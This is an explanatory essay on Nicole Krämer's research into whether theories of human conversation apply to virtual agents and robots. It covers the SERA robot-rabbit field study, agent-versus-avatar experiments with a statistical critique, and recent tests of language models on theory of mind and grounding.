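# Nicole Krämer on whether theories of human interaction apply to artificial agents

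## The question and the possible answers

Human-agent and human-robot interaction is a field between psychology and computer science that studies how people deal with machines that talk to them, assist them or keep them company. An artificial agent is a program or robot that interacts with a person without a human controlling it. A virtual agent appears on a screen, while a robot has a physical body. Psychologists have many theories about how people hold conversations, form attachments and take on social roles, but they developed them by studying how people interact with each other. It is not obvious that these theories still hold when one partner is a machine.

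Nicole Krämer, a social psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, studies how people respond to virtual agents and robots. Her experiments have tested, for example, whether viewers choose a more worthwhile television programme when a face on the screen asks them, and whether people behave differently towards a figure when they think it is a computer program rather than a person.

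In *Human-Agent and Human-Robot Interaction Theory*, Krämer, von der Pütten and Eimler (2012) asked whether human interaction with artificial agents needs its own theory. They considered three answers: researchers could use theories of human interaction as they are, amend them, or develop a totally new approach.

Studies of conversation, for example, indicate that speakers fit what they say to what they believe the listener already knows. A researcher who applies this finding unchanged would expect users to do the same with a robot, and would want the robot to do the same for its user. One who amends the theory would keep the expectation about users but add an account of what a robot can know, since it has no experience of things like eating or being ill. One who starts afresh would set the finding aside and work out from observation alone how people and robots come to understand each other,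 if at all.

The answer depends largely on whether the theory is supposed to describe the user or the agent. Krämer and her co-authors hold that, from the user's perspective, an exchange with an artificial agent resembles one with a fellow human. This claim is about what users do and expect, and it leaves open whether the agent can do its part. A theory may therefore describe the user very well while giving little help to the engineer who has to build the agent.

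### Two texts and a robot rabbit

In *Theory of Companions*, Krämer, Eimler and colleagues (2011) ask a question similar to the chapter's, but about companions, which are artificial agents meant to assist one user and keep them company over a long period. Three of the article's four authors, all but Sabine Payr, also wrote the chapter. The article came out first, in the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence*, but the chapter's reference list still gives it as submitted, so they must have been working on both at about the same time. The two draw on much the same literature about conversation and relationships. The chapter covers virtual agents and robots in general and presents experimental evidence alongside the theories, while the article focuses on long-term use and on whether theory can help a designer decide what a companion should say.

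The authors wrote the article for Social Engagement with Robots and Agents (SERA), a research project funded by the European Union. According to OFAI's *Sera*, a page of the Austrian institute for artificial intelligence research where Payr worked, she coordinated the project, which ran from 2009 to 2011 with four partners in four countries. Its core was a field study to see what happens when people live with a talking robot for days, which a single laboratory session cannot show.

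The robot was a modified Nabaztag, a commercial gadget shaped like a stylised rabbit, with movable ears and coloured lights on its front. It stood on a pedestal, usually with a camera above it, in the homes of people over 50 in Sheffield, and was meant to encourage them to keep to an exercise plan they had drawn up themselves. An infrared sensor detected when someone came near, and a hook for the house keys registered when the user went out and came back. The program used these two signals, along with a clock and the exercise plan, to choose what to talk about. In the morning the rabbit greeted the user, offered the weather forecast and asked about weighing. When the user took the keys off the hook, it mentioned the activity planned for that hour, and in the evening it asked how the user felt after the day's exercise.

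The original plan, recorded in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, was for three rounds, with three participants in the first and three new ones in each of the others. The team instead recruited six people in all, three for the first round, two more for the second and one more for the third, and those who had started stayed on. Each round lasted ten days. The plan had also included speech recognition, but the team never got it working well enough to install, so the rabbit spoke and its users answered by pressing a "yes" or a "no" button. From the second round on, they also held cards with words, numbers or faces against the rabbit's front. Participants in the first round had not taken well to any show of authority, so for the second the team gave the rabbit a shy, polite and self-deprecating character.

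The study produced more than 300 video recordings of very few people. The team changed several things at once between rounds and did not set out to test hypotheses, so the recordings can suggest ideas about life with a companion but cannot establish which feature of the rabbit caused which reaction. They do show that two users can react very differently. A retired woman of 65 named the rabbit Harvey, after the film, and felt sorry for it. She said she had known perfectly well it was a machine wired to a computer, and had talked to it because it talked to her. Another participant saw no reason to name it, found it ugly, and thought of it as a thing in the way.

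Krämer and colleagues divided sociability into three levels, solely to sort the theories that might apply to such a machine. The micro level is the conversation itself. Someone who hears a noise, for instance, assumes that the person next to them hears it too, and talks accordingly; a robot without a microphone breaks that assumption. The meso level is the relationship, including whether users feel that the reminders and weather forecasts they get are worth the trouble the robot causes them. The macro level is the role the machine plays, such as butler or health adviser. For the first two levels, they also considered a rival model, the way people deal with dogs and other pets, which appealed because a dog manages a relationship with its owner without being able to speak. Overall, they concluded that a theory of companions should start from human interaction and be amended for what is particular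 to machines.

### Agents and avatars

That answer presupposes that people respond socially to machines. To find out whether they respond as they would to a person, researchers need a fair comparison. Two figures on a screen can look and move exactly alike even though a program controls one and a person controls the other. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) uses a distinction that Jeremy Bailenson and Jim Blascovich drew in 2004. An avatar is a digital figure whose behaviour reflects what a specific person is doing, typically in real time, while an agent's behaviour reflects an algorithm designed to reach some goal. Players' figures in *World of Warcraft* are avatars. Max, a virtual character that has worked as a museum guide, is an agent because a program picks its next sentence and computes its gestures.

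This definition depends on who actually controls the figure. Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, instead used what the user believes. A figure is an avatar if others think it represents an actual person, and an agent if they think it is synthetic. They also applied these terms to books, where Harry Potter is an agent of sorts because readers know he is fictional, while Winston Churchill in a biography is an avatar. Belief is more useful than actual control for experiments, because researchers can show everyone the same figure with the same behaviour and vary only whether participants are told that a human or a program controls it. This variable is called "agency". Any difference between the groups must then come from the belief.

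### Why people respond socially to a machine

Von der Pütten and colleagues listed five explanations for why people are polite to programs, try to impress them or confide in them. The explanations lead to different expectations about users who know that their partner is a program, and they have different implications for whether theories of human interaction apply to artificial agents.

One explanation is that people treat a talking machine socially because the situation is new to them, and stop once they are used to it. If so, users who know that their partner is a program should respond socially at first and then less and less. Theories of human relationships would then be a poor guide, especially to artificial companions, because relationships with them have to last. In 2010 von der Pütten and her co-authors thought it impractical to test this, since most systems were too fragile to spend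 three weeks in an ordinary household. The SERA team did place a robot in homes for ten days at a time, and its users talked to it less often and more briefly as the days went by. This decline fits the novelty explanation, but it fits boredom equally well, because the robot's conversation hardly varied and the participants complained about that.

According to the deficit explanation, people respond socially because they lack something, such as technical knowledge, the experience of an adult or ordinary psychological and social functioning. A healthy, well-informed adult who knows that the partner is a program should therefore not respond socially. Theories of human interaction would apply only to users with such a deficit. Von der Pütten and her colleagues called this approach obsolete because many experiments had by then found social responses in healthy adults.

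Other writers have suggested that the user is really responding to the programmer, much as we may read a letter with gratitude or irritation without feeling either towards the paper. Theories of human interaction would then still apply, with the programmer as the partner and the machine as the channel, and knowing that the machine runs a program would change little, because the user could still be polite to the person who wrote it. Clifford Nass, whose group at Stanford did much of the early work on social responses to computers, reported that participants did not have the programmer in mind. The evidence from the field study with the rabbit is less clear. The participant who found the rabbit ugly enjoyed the messages that one of the researchers sent her through it, and both she and the owner of "Harvey" kept talking to it partly to help the research. People who have met a machine's makers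 may well have them in mind, at least some of the time.

The 2012 chapter builds on an explanation that Nass and Moon called ethopoeia. It starts from social cues, which are features normally found in people. Examples are speech in natural language, replies that depend on what the user has just said, and jobs that people used to do, such as teaching. A cue sets off a script, a well-practised routine for dealing with others, which the user follows without considering whether it suits a machine. Nass and Moon call this mindlessness, the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for failing to draw new distinctions in a situation that looks familiar. Byron Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary reason: human brains developed when only humans behaved socially, so anything that behaved that way was a person.

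Ethopoeia differs from anthropomorphism, the belief that a computer has human qualities. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of their findings, along with the idea that people respond socially on purpose. Their participants denied treating the computer as a person and said that doing so would be inappropriate, yet their behaviour followed social rules. On this account, users who know that their partner is a program should respond just as they would to a human being, provided that the cues are the same. Existing theories of human interaction would then apply to any machine with enough social cues.

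The number of cues needed is less settled. In the original version, the presence of some cues is enough. Nass and Moon also supposed that a computer with more human characteristics is more likely to elicit social behaviour, and von der Pütten and colleagues made this a separate hypothesis, which they called the revised ethopoeia concept. It holds that the response grows with the number of cues, while the belief about who is in control still makes no difference.

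In Blascovich's threshold model of social influence, the user's belief matters much more. The model centres on social verification, the user's sense of being in a meaningful exchange with someone else and of sharing a reality with them. Social verification rises with agency, the degree to which the user believes the figure is human, and with behavioural realism, how closely the figure's behaviour resembles a person's. Social influence begins only when the two together lift social verification over a threshold, and a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other. A figure that the user believes to be human therefore crosses the threshold even if it moves crudely, while one known to be a program must behave almost perfectly. According to Blascovich and Beall, movement such as a nod, a glance or a change of expression contributes most to this realism, and photographic likeness contributes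 least.

If the model is correct, theories of human interaction apply to machines only under a condition that the theories themselves do not contain, and that would have been hard for the robots of 2011 to meet. But Blascovich and Beall attached two qualifications that considerably reduce the contrast with ethopoeia. First, automatic reactions do not depend on agency. People flinch about equally when a virtual figure suddenly throws a punch at them, whether a person or a program controls it, and they also keep their distance from figures they know to be programs. Second, a known program can have influence without much realism when little is at stake for the user. Most people have little at stake in a chat about the weather, for example, compared with falling in love. Even on the threshold model, then, a plastic rabbit might get a social response to its weather forecast, though it would get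 one less easily to advice about the user's weight.

The two accounts therefore make the same predictions about flinching and small talk, but different ones about deliberate behaviour in matters the user cares about. An experiment that finds no difference between agents and avatars in some automatic reaction cannot decide between them. They also differ on the effect of realism. The threshold model predicts that more realistic behaviour will help an agent a great deal but an avatar hardly at all, since the avatar is already over the threshold, while the revised ethopoeia concept predicts that it will help both equally. To test the accounts against each other, an experimenter has to vary both the behaviour and whether users believe they are facing an agent or an avatar in the same experiment, as von der Pütten and colleagues did.

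## Testing whether people respond to a machine as to a person

Before that experiment, researchers mostly used a simpler test. They took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. For example, people tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In the 1990s Clifford Nass's group found that users likewise rated a computer more favourably when it asked for the rating itself than when an identical computer in another room did.

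In *Media Equation Revisited*, Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009) repeated the test with Max, the virtual museum guide. Sixty-three people talked to Max for ten minutes and then evaluated it. Max questioned one group itself, a second group filled in a paper questionnaire while facing Max, and a third did so in another room. People rated Max as more competent when it questioned them than when they filled in the questionnaire in front of it, but their ratings on the other three scales were no higher. The researchers ruled out the possibility that participants had been thinking of Max's programmer.

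Krämer, Bente and Piesk (2003) studied the wish to make a good impression. According to von der Pütten and colleagues, participants could choose between a documentary about Albert Einstein, a James Bond film and the day's television listings. They were more likely to choose the documentary when a human-looking figure on the screen asked them than when the system used only text or only speech.

The politeness finding looks less secure than it did in 2009. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the original experiment on desktop computers with 132 people, whereas Nass's group had compared 20. The average rating was 5.7 whether the same computer or a different one asked for it. In the original, the averages were 5.6 for the same computer and 4.5 for a different one. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially only to technology that is still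 new, which would revive the novelty explanation. But the original groups had only ten people each, so the first result may have been a fluke.

Nobody in these experiments thought they were dealing with a human, so even a solid politeness effect would not show that people respond to a machine as they would to a person. The experiments can show that a face or a direct question changes what people do. Studies that did compare responses to a supposed human and a supposed machine had mixed results. An audience typically makes people worse at unpractised tasks and should make them better at practised ones. In the research that von der Pütten and colleagues reviewed, people did worse at an unpractised task in front of a supposed human than in front of a program, but they did not do better at a practised one. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people smiled more at an interviewer they thought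 was human than at one they thought was a computer, but rated the two no differently.

### A listener that nods

For their 2010 experiment, von der Pütten and colleagues recruited 83 adults from the Los Angeles area through Craigslist and paid each 20 dollars. Everyone sat in front of the same female figure on a large screen. The figure asked what their most special experience of the previous day had been, which of their characteristics they were most proud of, and what the biggest disappointment in their life had been.

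The experimenters told half the participants that the figure was a software program that could see and hear them through a camera and a microphone. They told the other half that it copied the head and body movements of another participant in a different room, who would ask three set questions and then listen. There was no other participant. A recorded woman's voice asked the questions in every condition, so that it could pass for a real person's, and an experimenter started each recording by hand.

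The researchers also varied how the figure listened. For half of each group, it gave quick double nods while the participant was speaking and one slow nod at the end of each answer. The program timed the double nods from the participant's voice and movements. For the other half, the figure stared without nodding, though it still breathed, blinked and shifted its posture. This 2 by 2 design combined the two beliefs with the two ways of listening, giving four groups of 20 to 22 people.

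The original version of ethopoeia predicts no difference between the four groups, since even the staring figure has a face and a voice. The revised version predicts stronger responses from both groups that saw nodding. The threshold model predicts a weaker response only from the people who faced a staring figure and knew it was a program.

The researchers compared the groups on about twenty measures, including mood, impressions of the figure, rapport, social presence (the feeling of being with another social being) and the number of words spoken. Belief affected only one of them, a mood the article calls "negative low-dominance". People who thought they had talked to a program felt more afraid, ashamed and distressed afterwards. Belief did not affect how much people talked, how they judged the figure or how intimate their answers were.

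Nodding affected three measures. People who saw the figure nod spoke 226 words on average, against 119 for those who saw it stare, and had a stronger sense that they and the figure were aware of each other. They also thought the figure was weaker, more naive and less honest. Von der Pütten and her colleagues suggest that a listener who nods at everything looks submissive, and they warn designers that adding human behaviour to an agent can have side effects. A few very talkative people may account for much of the difference in words, because the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 221 words among those who saw nodding, almost as large as the average.

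Belief and nodding did not interact, so nodding made no more difference to people who thought they faced a program than to those who thought they faced a human. The researchers concluded that the results did not support the threshold model and fitted ethopoeia better, if ethopoeia is given a role for behaviour. They also considered the objection that a few nods are too crude to count as realistic. They replied that if the nodding figure was still below the threshold, belief should have made a large difference whether or not the figure nodded, and it did not.

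### A figure or a line of text

Every participant in the 2010 experiment faced a figure with a human face and voice, so it could show what nodding adds but not what happens when nearly all social cues are missing. In *Does Humanity Matter?*, Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues (2012) replaced the staring figure with a text window. Ninety people answered the same three questions aloud. Half heard the questions from the nodding figure, and half read them on the screen. Again, the experimenters told some participants that their partner was a program and others that it was another participant next door.

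In the text conditions, people who believed their partner was human saw a window designed to support that belief. It looked like a messenger service, and each question appeared only after 15 to 30 seconds, during which a status line showed that the other participant was typing. People who believed their partner was a program saw a plain window, so the two groups differed in slightly more than their belief.

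This time belief affected only social presence, which averaged 4.18 on a seven-point scale among people who thought their partner was human and 3.24 among those who thought it was a program. The cues affected three of the twenty measures. People who saw the figure felt more mutual awareness, paid more attention to their partner and described it less negatively. They did not talk more or reveal more about themselves than people who read the questions. As before, the two factors did not interact.

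Appel and her colleagues gave little weight to the effect of belief because of how the presence scale is worded. One item, for instance, is about whether "the person" seems conscious and alive. Someone who has just been told that the partner is a program can hardly agree, whatever the conversation felt like. The researchers had a similar doubt about attention. A written question stays on the screen, while a spoken one is lost if the listener misses it, so people may have attended to the figure for practical rather than social reasons.

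### How much the two experiments can show

Both articles conclude that social cues matter more than belief, based largely on a count of significant results. A result is significant here if its p-value is below .05. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the groups do not really differ. With twenty measures, chance alone will produce about one significant result for belief and one for cues (20 × .05 = 1).

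The single effect of belief in 2010 is therefore what one would expect if belief made no difference. The three effects of nodding are only somewhat more than chance would usually produce. If the measures were independent, about 8% of such experiments would yield three or more effects by chance.

The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives .0025. It is strict when measures overlap, as these do, but it shows which results are robust.

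| Experiment | What varied | Measure affected | p | Below .0025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Belief | Fear, shame and distress | .022 | No |
| 2010 | Nodding | Words spoken | .008 | No |
| 2010 | Nodding | Figure seems weak and naive | .018 | No |
| 2010 | Nodding | Mutual awareness | .035 | No |
| 2012 | Belief | Social presence | .001 | Yes |
| 2012 | Figure or text | Mutual awareness | < .001 | Yes |
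| 2012 | Figure or text | Attention to the partner | .010 | No |
| 2012 | Figure or text | Negative view of the partner | .036 | No |

For the last row, the text of the 2012 article gives a test statistic of F = 15.207, which is the value for mutual awareness. The article's table gives F = 4.516, which fits the group averages.

No result from 2010 passes the stricter test. Two from 2012 do, but neither is very informative. The result for belief relies on the presence scale, whose wording is a problem, and the result for cues is that people feel more aware of a partner they can see, which is hardly surprising. Together, the experiments give little reason to rank cues above belief.

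They also cannot show that belief makes no difference. Each comparison involved two groups of about 42 to 45 people. Groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for social psychology, and will often miss smaller ones. Even if two such groups had the same average, the true difference could be as much as 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The test of the threshold model is weaker still, because the model's main prediction in 2010 concerned only the 20 people who faced a staring figure and knew it was a program. Von der Pütten and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem, noting that ethopoeia predicts no difference and that failing to find one does not prove there is none.

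### Did participants believe the story?

Belief might also seem not to matter because participants did not believe what they were told. Rubo and Neumann (2025), in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, point out that experiments of this kind usually deceive only the group told that they are interacting with a participant next door, since everyone is in fact facing a program. If some people in that group don't believe this, both groups contain people who think they are talking to a program, and the measured effect of belief shrinks or disappears even if the real effect exists. The result then looks like support for ethopoeia.

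Rubo and Neumann count such deception in 19 of the 20 studies in one recent meta-analysis of this research, a statistical summary of many experiments. They name the 2012 experiment among those that did not ask participants whether they believed the story, and the 2010 article mentions no such check either. Participants in both studies could easily have doubted the story, because the supposed other participant asked three personal questions in a fixed order and never responded in words to anything they said, although the instructions gave a reason for this.

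Suspicion can also push results the other way, because participants who guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. This is easier to do on a questionnaire than in behaviour. Rubo and Neumann use this to explain why meta-analyses find that people report more social presence with supposed humans than with programs but do not behave differently towards them. In the 2012 results, belief likewise changed the presence people reported but not how much they said.

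These reasons for doubt don't show that belief matters, because nobody knows how many participants were suspicious. Rubo and Neumann would prefer that researchers tell participants truthfully whether they are dealing with a human or a program, and accept that the two will then differ in more than the label. They also want studies to go beyond brief courtesies and examine, for instance, whether people form lasting bonds with an agent. Modern chatbots make honest experiments easier because they can hold a conversation without anyone pretending they are human.

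### Closeness to a language model

A larger experiment from Freiburg and Heidelberg does find an effect of belief. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, published by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues in January 2026, reports two connected online studies with 492 German university students. The students typed answers to a series of questions and after each one read their partner's answer to the same question. Some had small talk, while others had "deep talk" about matters such as their most treasured memory. Afterwards they showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles.

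Participants had no live partner. The researchers had collected the replies beforehand, some from students in a laboratory and some from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which they had asked to invent six students and answer as them. This kept the replies the same whatever the participants believed, but it also meant that none were written in response to what the participant had said.

In the first study, all participants believed their partner was human. After deep talk, they felt closer to the partner if a language model, PaLM 2, had written the replies (4.48 on the nine-point scale) than if a human had (3.85, p = .028). After small talk, the human replies scored higher, but not significantly. The students invented by the model revealed more about themselves than the real ones did, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. The study used only six human writers and six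 invented characters, so other human writers might have done better. PaLM 2 was also far behind the models of late 2026.

The second study used only deep talk and varied the label, so some people read human replies labelled "AI" and others read the model's replies labelled "human". Closeness averaged 4.17 when the partner was supposedly human and 3.72 when it was supposedly an AI (p = .028). People also wrote less to a supposed AI, averaging 182 words compared with 198 to a supposed human. The model's advantage was not significantly larger under the human label than under the AI label (p = .155), so the data do not establish the claim in the article's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human".

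The effect of the label itself is better supported, even though its p-value is no lower than several that fail the stricter test above. Kleinert and colleagues preregistered the prediction and tested it on one main measure of closeness rather than twenty. They also excluded six people who had voiced doubts about the live partner. The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment with groups as small as those in the 2010 and 2012 studies would miss an effect of that size roughly four times out of five, so the null results of those studies are compatible with it.

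The claim that belief hardly matters is therefore too strong, at least for personal conversations. Ethopoeia in its original form allows for no effect of the label. But people who knew or believed they were dealing with an AI still came to feel closer to it, by about 1.0 point between the opening questions and the end, compared with 1.2 points for people who believed their partner was human. More than half of the final gap between the labels already existed before the deep talk began. Believing the partner was an AI seems to have lowered people's initial closeness more than it reduced the later rise. In both groups, people grew closer by exchanging personal answers, much as strangers do.

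## Applying theories of conversation

The German students in the closeness experiments read replies that the researchers had collected beforehand, so it made no difference whether their partner understood them. In an ordinary conversation, each partner has to choose words the other can follow and notice when the other has not understood. Krämer and her co-authors placed the abilities this requires on the micro level of their 2011 article and described them with theories of perspective taking, common ground and theory of mind.

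### What speakers assume about each other

Perspective taking means working out what someone else knows, thinks and feels. A person giving directions might name a pub to a neighbour but describe the building to a tourist. In 1991 the psychologists Robert Krauss and Susan Fussell reviewed studies in which speakers adjusted their messages to what they thought the listener knew. The speakers' estimates were fairly accurate, though biased towards what they knew themselves. Krauss and Fussell therefore regarded these estimates as hypotheses that speakers revise, for instance when the listener looks puzzled.

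The psychologist Herbert Clark uses "common ground" to mean the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and believe they share. Some of it comes from belonging to the same community. The largest such community is humanity, so people take for granted that others have names and need to eat. The two people build the rest from what they have seen, done and said together.

Clark called the process of adding to common ground "grounding". After one partner says something, both work towards the belief that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. A nod is often enough evidence. People look for such evidence from machines too, so a telephone button that doesn't beep is confusing.

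Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. People need it in conversation because words rarely convey everything a speaker means. A guest who says the room is cold may want the host to close the window. Krämer had already written a chapter in 2008 on theory of mind as a prerequisite for modelling communication with virtual humans.

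Psychologists disagree about how people infer what others think and want. According to "theory-theory", they apply general beliefs about how minds work, for example that people look for things where they last saw them. These beliefs may be innate or learned. According to the simulation view, people imagine themselves in the other person's position and observe what they themselves would think or want. Some psychologists combine the two views.

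All these accounts assume that both partners are human. A person's own mind is a useful model of another mind only if the two work alike, and the general beliefs in theory-theory are beliefs about people. Krämer and her co-authors recalled Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. They thought speech was similarly useless to a robot that lacked the concepts people take for granted. A robot had no mind of its own to simulate with, and no agent at the time had a model of its user complete enough to take the place of a theory.

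### The swimming trip

Their example comes from an early recording of the robot rabbit. A participant came into the room wearing a Liverpool scarf, put a jacket aside and picked up the house keys. The rabbit said it looked as if the participant was going swimming, asked the participant to press the video button and added "Have a good time". The participant replied that this was wrong. The rabbit said "Recording on", presumably because the participant had pressed the button. The participant explained that the swim "has been abandoned", but the rabbit did not react.

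A person would have noticed that the user had no sports bag. The rabbit could not see, but Krämer and her co-authors thought the time of day might have helped, because it was a more usual time for lunch than for sport. They concluded that the rabbit lacked common ground and a theory of mind. In their rewritten version of the exchange, the rabbit responds to the correction by asking whether the user is going to lunch. When the user says yes, the rabbit wishes them a good time.

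This rewriting assumes that the rabbit could understand the correction, but it had no speech recognition, so knowing about mealtimes would not have helped. Lunch is also just another guess, and the user's "yes" is invented. The more basic failure was in grounding, because the user gave the right information twice and got no sign that the rabbit had received it.

Other participants had similar trouble. In *Robotic Rabbit Companions* (2012), Heylen, van Dijk and Nijholt report that when the owner of "Harvey" went to the opera one evening, the rabbit inferred that she was going swimming or to her aqua class. In another home, the rabbit often addressed the participant's husband because its infrared sensor detected that someone was passing but not who. Heylen and colleagues trace most of the participants' frustration to such remarks, which came at the wrong time or concerned the wrong activity.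 They attribute these errors to poor "situational awareness" and suspect that fixing them would require better sensors, better design methods and more intelligence.

For the second round, the team found a simpler fix that let users correct the rabbit, which still had no knowledge of human life. If the rabbit named the wrong activity, users could hold up the card with a frowning face. The rabbit asked them to confirm that it had been mistaken, and could then change what it said when they came home. If the plan listed nothing, the rabbit asked whether they were going out, since people also picked up their keys to let in visitors or take out the rubbish.

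### Knowledge a designer can supply

Krämer and her co-authors knew that a full theory of mind would require solving two old problems in artificial intelligence: giving machines common sense and a model of each user. They proposed the more modest approach of sorting the necessary knowledge into types, then determining which types a designer could supply with reasonable effort and where a workaround would be enough.

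Their matrix classifies knowledge along two dimensions. Knowledge is general if it applies to all users and individual if it concerns a particular one. It is also either static, if the system can treat it as fixed, or dynamic, if it changes over time.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| General | **Example:** when to say good morning. **How to build it:** the designer writes it into the program. | **Example:** how people address each other as they become better acquainted. **How to build it:** the designer programs the change, and a date or a number of conversations triggers it. |
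| Individual | **Example:** the user's exercise plan. **How to build it:** the team asks in an interview, or the user enters it on a screen. | **Example:** how this user's relationship with the robot is developing. **How to build it:** the robot learns and adapts during use. |

Designers supply much of the general, static knowledge without noticing, because they share it with their users. Supplying this knowledge becomes difficult when they want to adapt the system for another culture and have to spell out what they had assumed. Many abilities also need more than one type of knowledge. To manage a relationship, for instance, a robot needs knowledge of both how relationships usually develop and how the current one is going.

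The individual, dynamic cell is the hardest because nobody can fill it in advance. A designer can write a greeting, schedule a change in tone or enter an exercise plan before the robot reaches the user's home. Once there, the robot has to collect evidence itself, interpret it and revise what it has stored. Someone who skips a swim may be ill, tired of swimming or busy, and a tactful companion would say something different in each case.

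The matrix also shows what is wrong with the lunch question. The fact that people eat at midday is general, static knowledge. The plan to go swimming was individual and, for the rabbit, static. The rabbit did not know that the user had dropped the plan, and better knowledge of mealtimes would not have supplied this information, which is individual and dynamic.

### Does human conversation have to be the model?

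Krämer and her co-authors nevertheless concluded that designers have to model the basic requirements of human conversation. They argued that people communicate automatically and cannot easily stop just because their partner is a robot. Users could learn ten special sentences for it, but this would not satisfy them for long and would add to their habits without removing any. In the recordings, people who knew that the rabbit did not understand them still corrected it at length.

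The main alternative that Krämer and her co-authors considered was communication between people and dogs, which the robotics researchers Kerstin Dautenhahn and Aude Billard had proposed as a model in 1999. At the time, researchers assumed that a dog learns to communicate with people during its own lifetime, so a robot might learn to adapt to its owner in the same way. Krämer's team countered with later work by Michael Tomasello and Ádám Miklósi, who attribute the ability largely to thousands of years of selection by humans. Dogs can follow human gestures, and when they cannot solve a task, they look back and forth between it and a person to get help. Like human abilities, these would be hard for engineers to isolate and copy. People also communicate with dogs much as they do with each other, even talking to them, so a designer who chose the dog as a model would still have to account for human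 habits of communication.

People get on well with dogs, which probably do not understand most of what their owners tell them. This suggests that a partner can cope with human habits without having human abilities. Krämer and her co-authors accept that people may expect less of a dog, but they treat expectations as part of the relationship rather than the conversation. Designers will find it hard to separate the relationship from the conversation, because an agent's speech affects what people expect of it. People don't mind when a dog doesn't understand a change of plan, but an artificial rabbit that talks about swimming gives its user reason to expect an answer.

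The argument also relies too heavily on facts about users to reach a conclusion about machines. Users' habits help determine which behaviour they will find natural, such as responding to a correction, but not how the machine has to produce it. A lift button that lights up gives people the evidence they look for that their call has registered, although the lift has no concept of a passenger. An engineer can therefore use theories of conversation to decide what a companion should do, but the theories don't show that it needs a human-like mind to do it.

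Users' habits are also less fixed than the argument requires. The 2011 article mentions that people speak more slowly and give simpler answers when a system has technical shortcomings. According to Heylen and colleagues, Harvey's owner left her keys on the hook and used a second set when she was only bringing in the washing, so that the rabbit would not ask her the usual questions. She had worked out what it could detect and adapted to it, as one would expect from the theory of perspective taking. The theory applies well to users, but it does not imply that they will treat a robot as a human listener.

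Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi (2021), in *Communication Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, object to models that describe the human and the robot with the same components. People differ in what they know and can do, but they can usually count on having similar needs and much shared background, whereas a person and a robot cannot. The researchers expect this to remain true even if robots improve greatly.

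They also reply to the claim that there is no real alternative to theories of human interaction. They agree that such theories show what people will expect from a robot. But human-like behaviour can raise expectations that the robot fails to meet, and copying people may keep designers from trying other bodies and behaviours. Their model describes the human and the robot separately, though it too builds on a theory of human communication, in which partners move towards mutual understanding without ever fully reaching it. The disagreement is therefore more about how to amend human theories than about whether to use them.

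The difference matters in practice. When the rabbit said that it "looks like" the user was going swimming, it implied that it had seen something. If it had said instead that the keys were off the hook and the plan listed a swim, the user would have known what the remark was based on and why it might be wrong. Thomas Hellström and Suna Bensch make this an explicit goal in one of the models that Frijns and colleagues review, in which a robot's communication should reduce the mismatch between what the robot is doing and what the person thinks it is doing.

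### What language models have changed

The 2011 account of what machines lack is now partly out of date. Clark stressed how many basic concepts people take for granted, and Krämer and her co-authors doubted that anyone could compile them. Language models acquire much of this knowledge from text, so designers do not have to list facts about lunch or swimming. The models can also draw on descriptions of how relationships usually develop and read a user's exercise plan. This covers much of three cells of the matrix, although a model that has learned a fact may not use it at the right moment.

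Whether language models have a theory of mind is more disputed. Researchers often test this with false-belief tasks. In one example, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the character thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many newly written tasks as six-year-old children. But Tomer Ullman had found that GPT-3.5 could pass a standard task and then fail when a small change to the story removed the false belief. Łukasik and Gut (2025), in *From robots to chatbots*, take success on such tests as evidence of human-like social cognition. Ullman's result is a reason to be cautious about that inference, at least when it rests on a single correct answer.

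Games offer a different test, because players have to act on what they infer about an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. A program played the employer, choosing at the same time whether to inspect and adapting to the player's behaviour. To do well, players had to anticipate how their own choices would influence the employer.

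GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points, not significantly different from the average for 67 people (p = .123), though people could still have an advantage of up to about 0.6 standard deviations. DeepSeek earned 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2, both well below the human average. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to the opponent and did better than people.

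A model can score well without predicting its opponent correctly. Sohail and colleagues also asked three of the models to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. All three earned more this way, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance. Tracking one opponent's changing behaviour belongs in the individual, dynamic cell, but these games offer few options and give feedback after every move, whereas a companion that misjudges why its user skipped a swim may never get feedback.

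Grounding seems to be a more persistent weakness. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models asked for clarification, acknowledged answers and made other grounding moves far less often than people did. The models tended to proceed as if common ground already existed. An obvious remedy is for models to ask more clarifying questions, but *Is That Clear?* warns that users who feel understood as a result may check the answer less carefully, even if it contains errors.

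In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to common ground over months of conversation. In one of their scenarios, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches on the user's behalf. In one version the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on without responding. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an assistant that always declines, or always asks, scores zero. One that decided by coin toss would score about 0.25.

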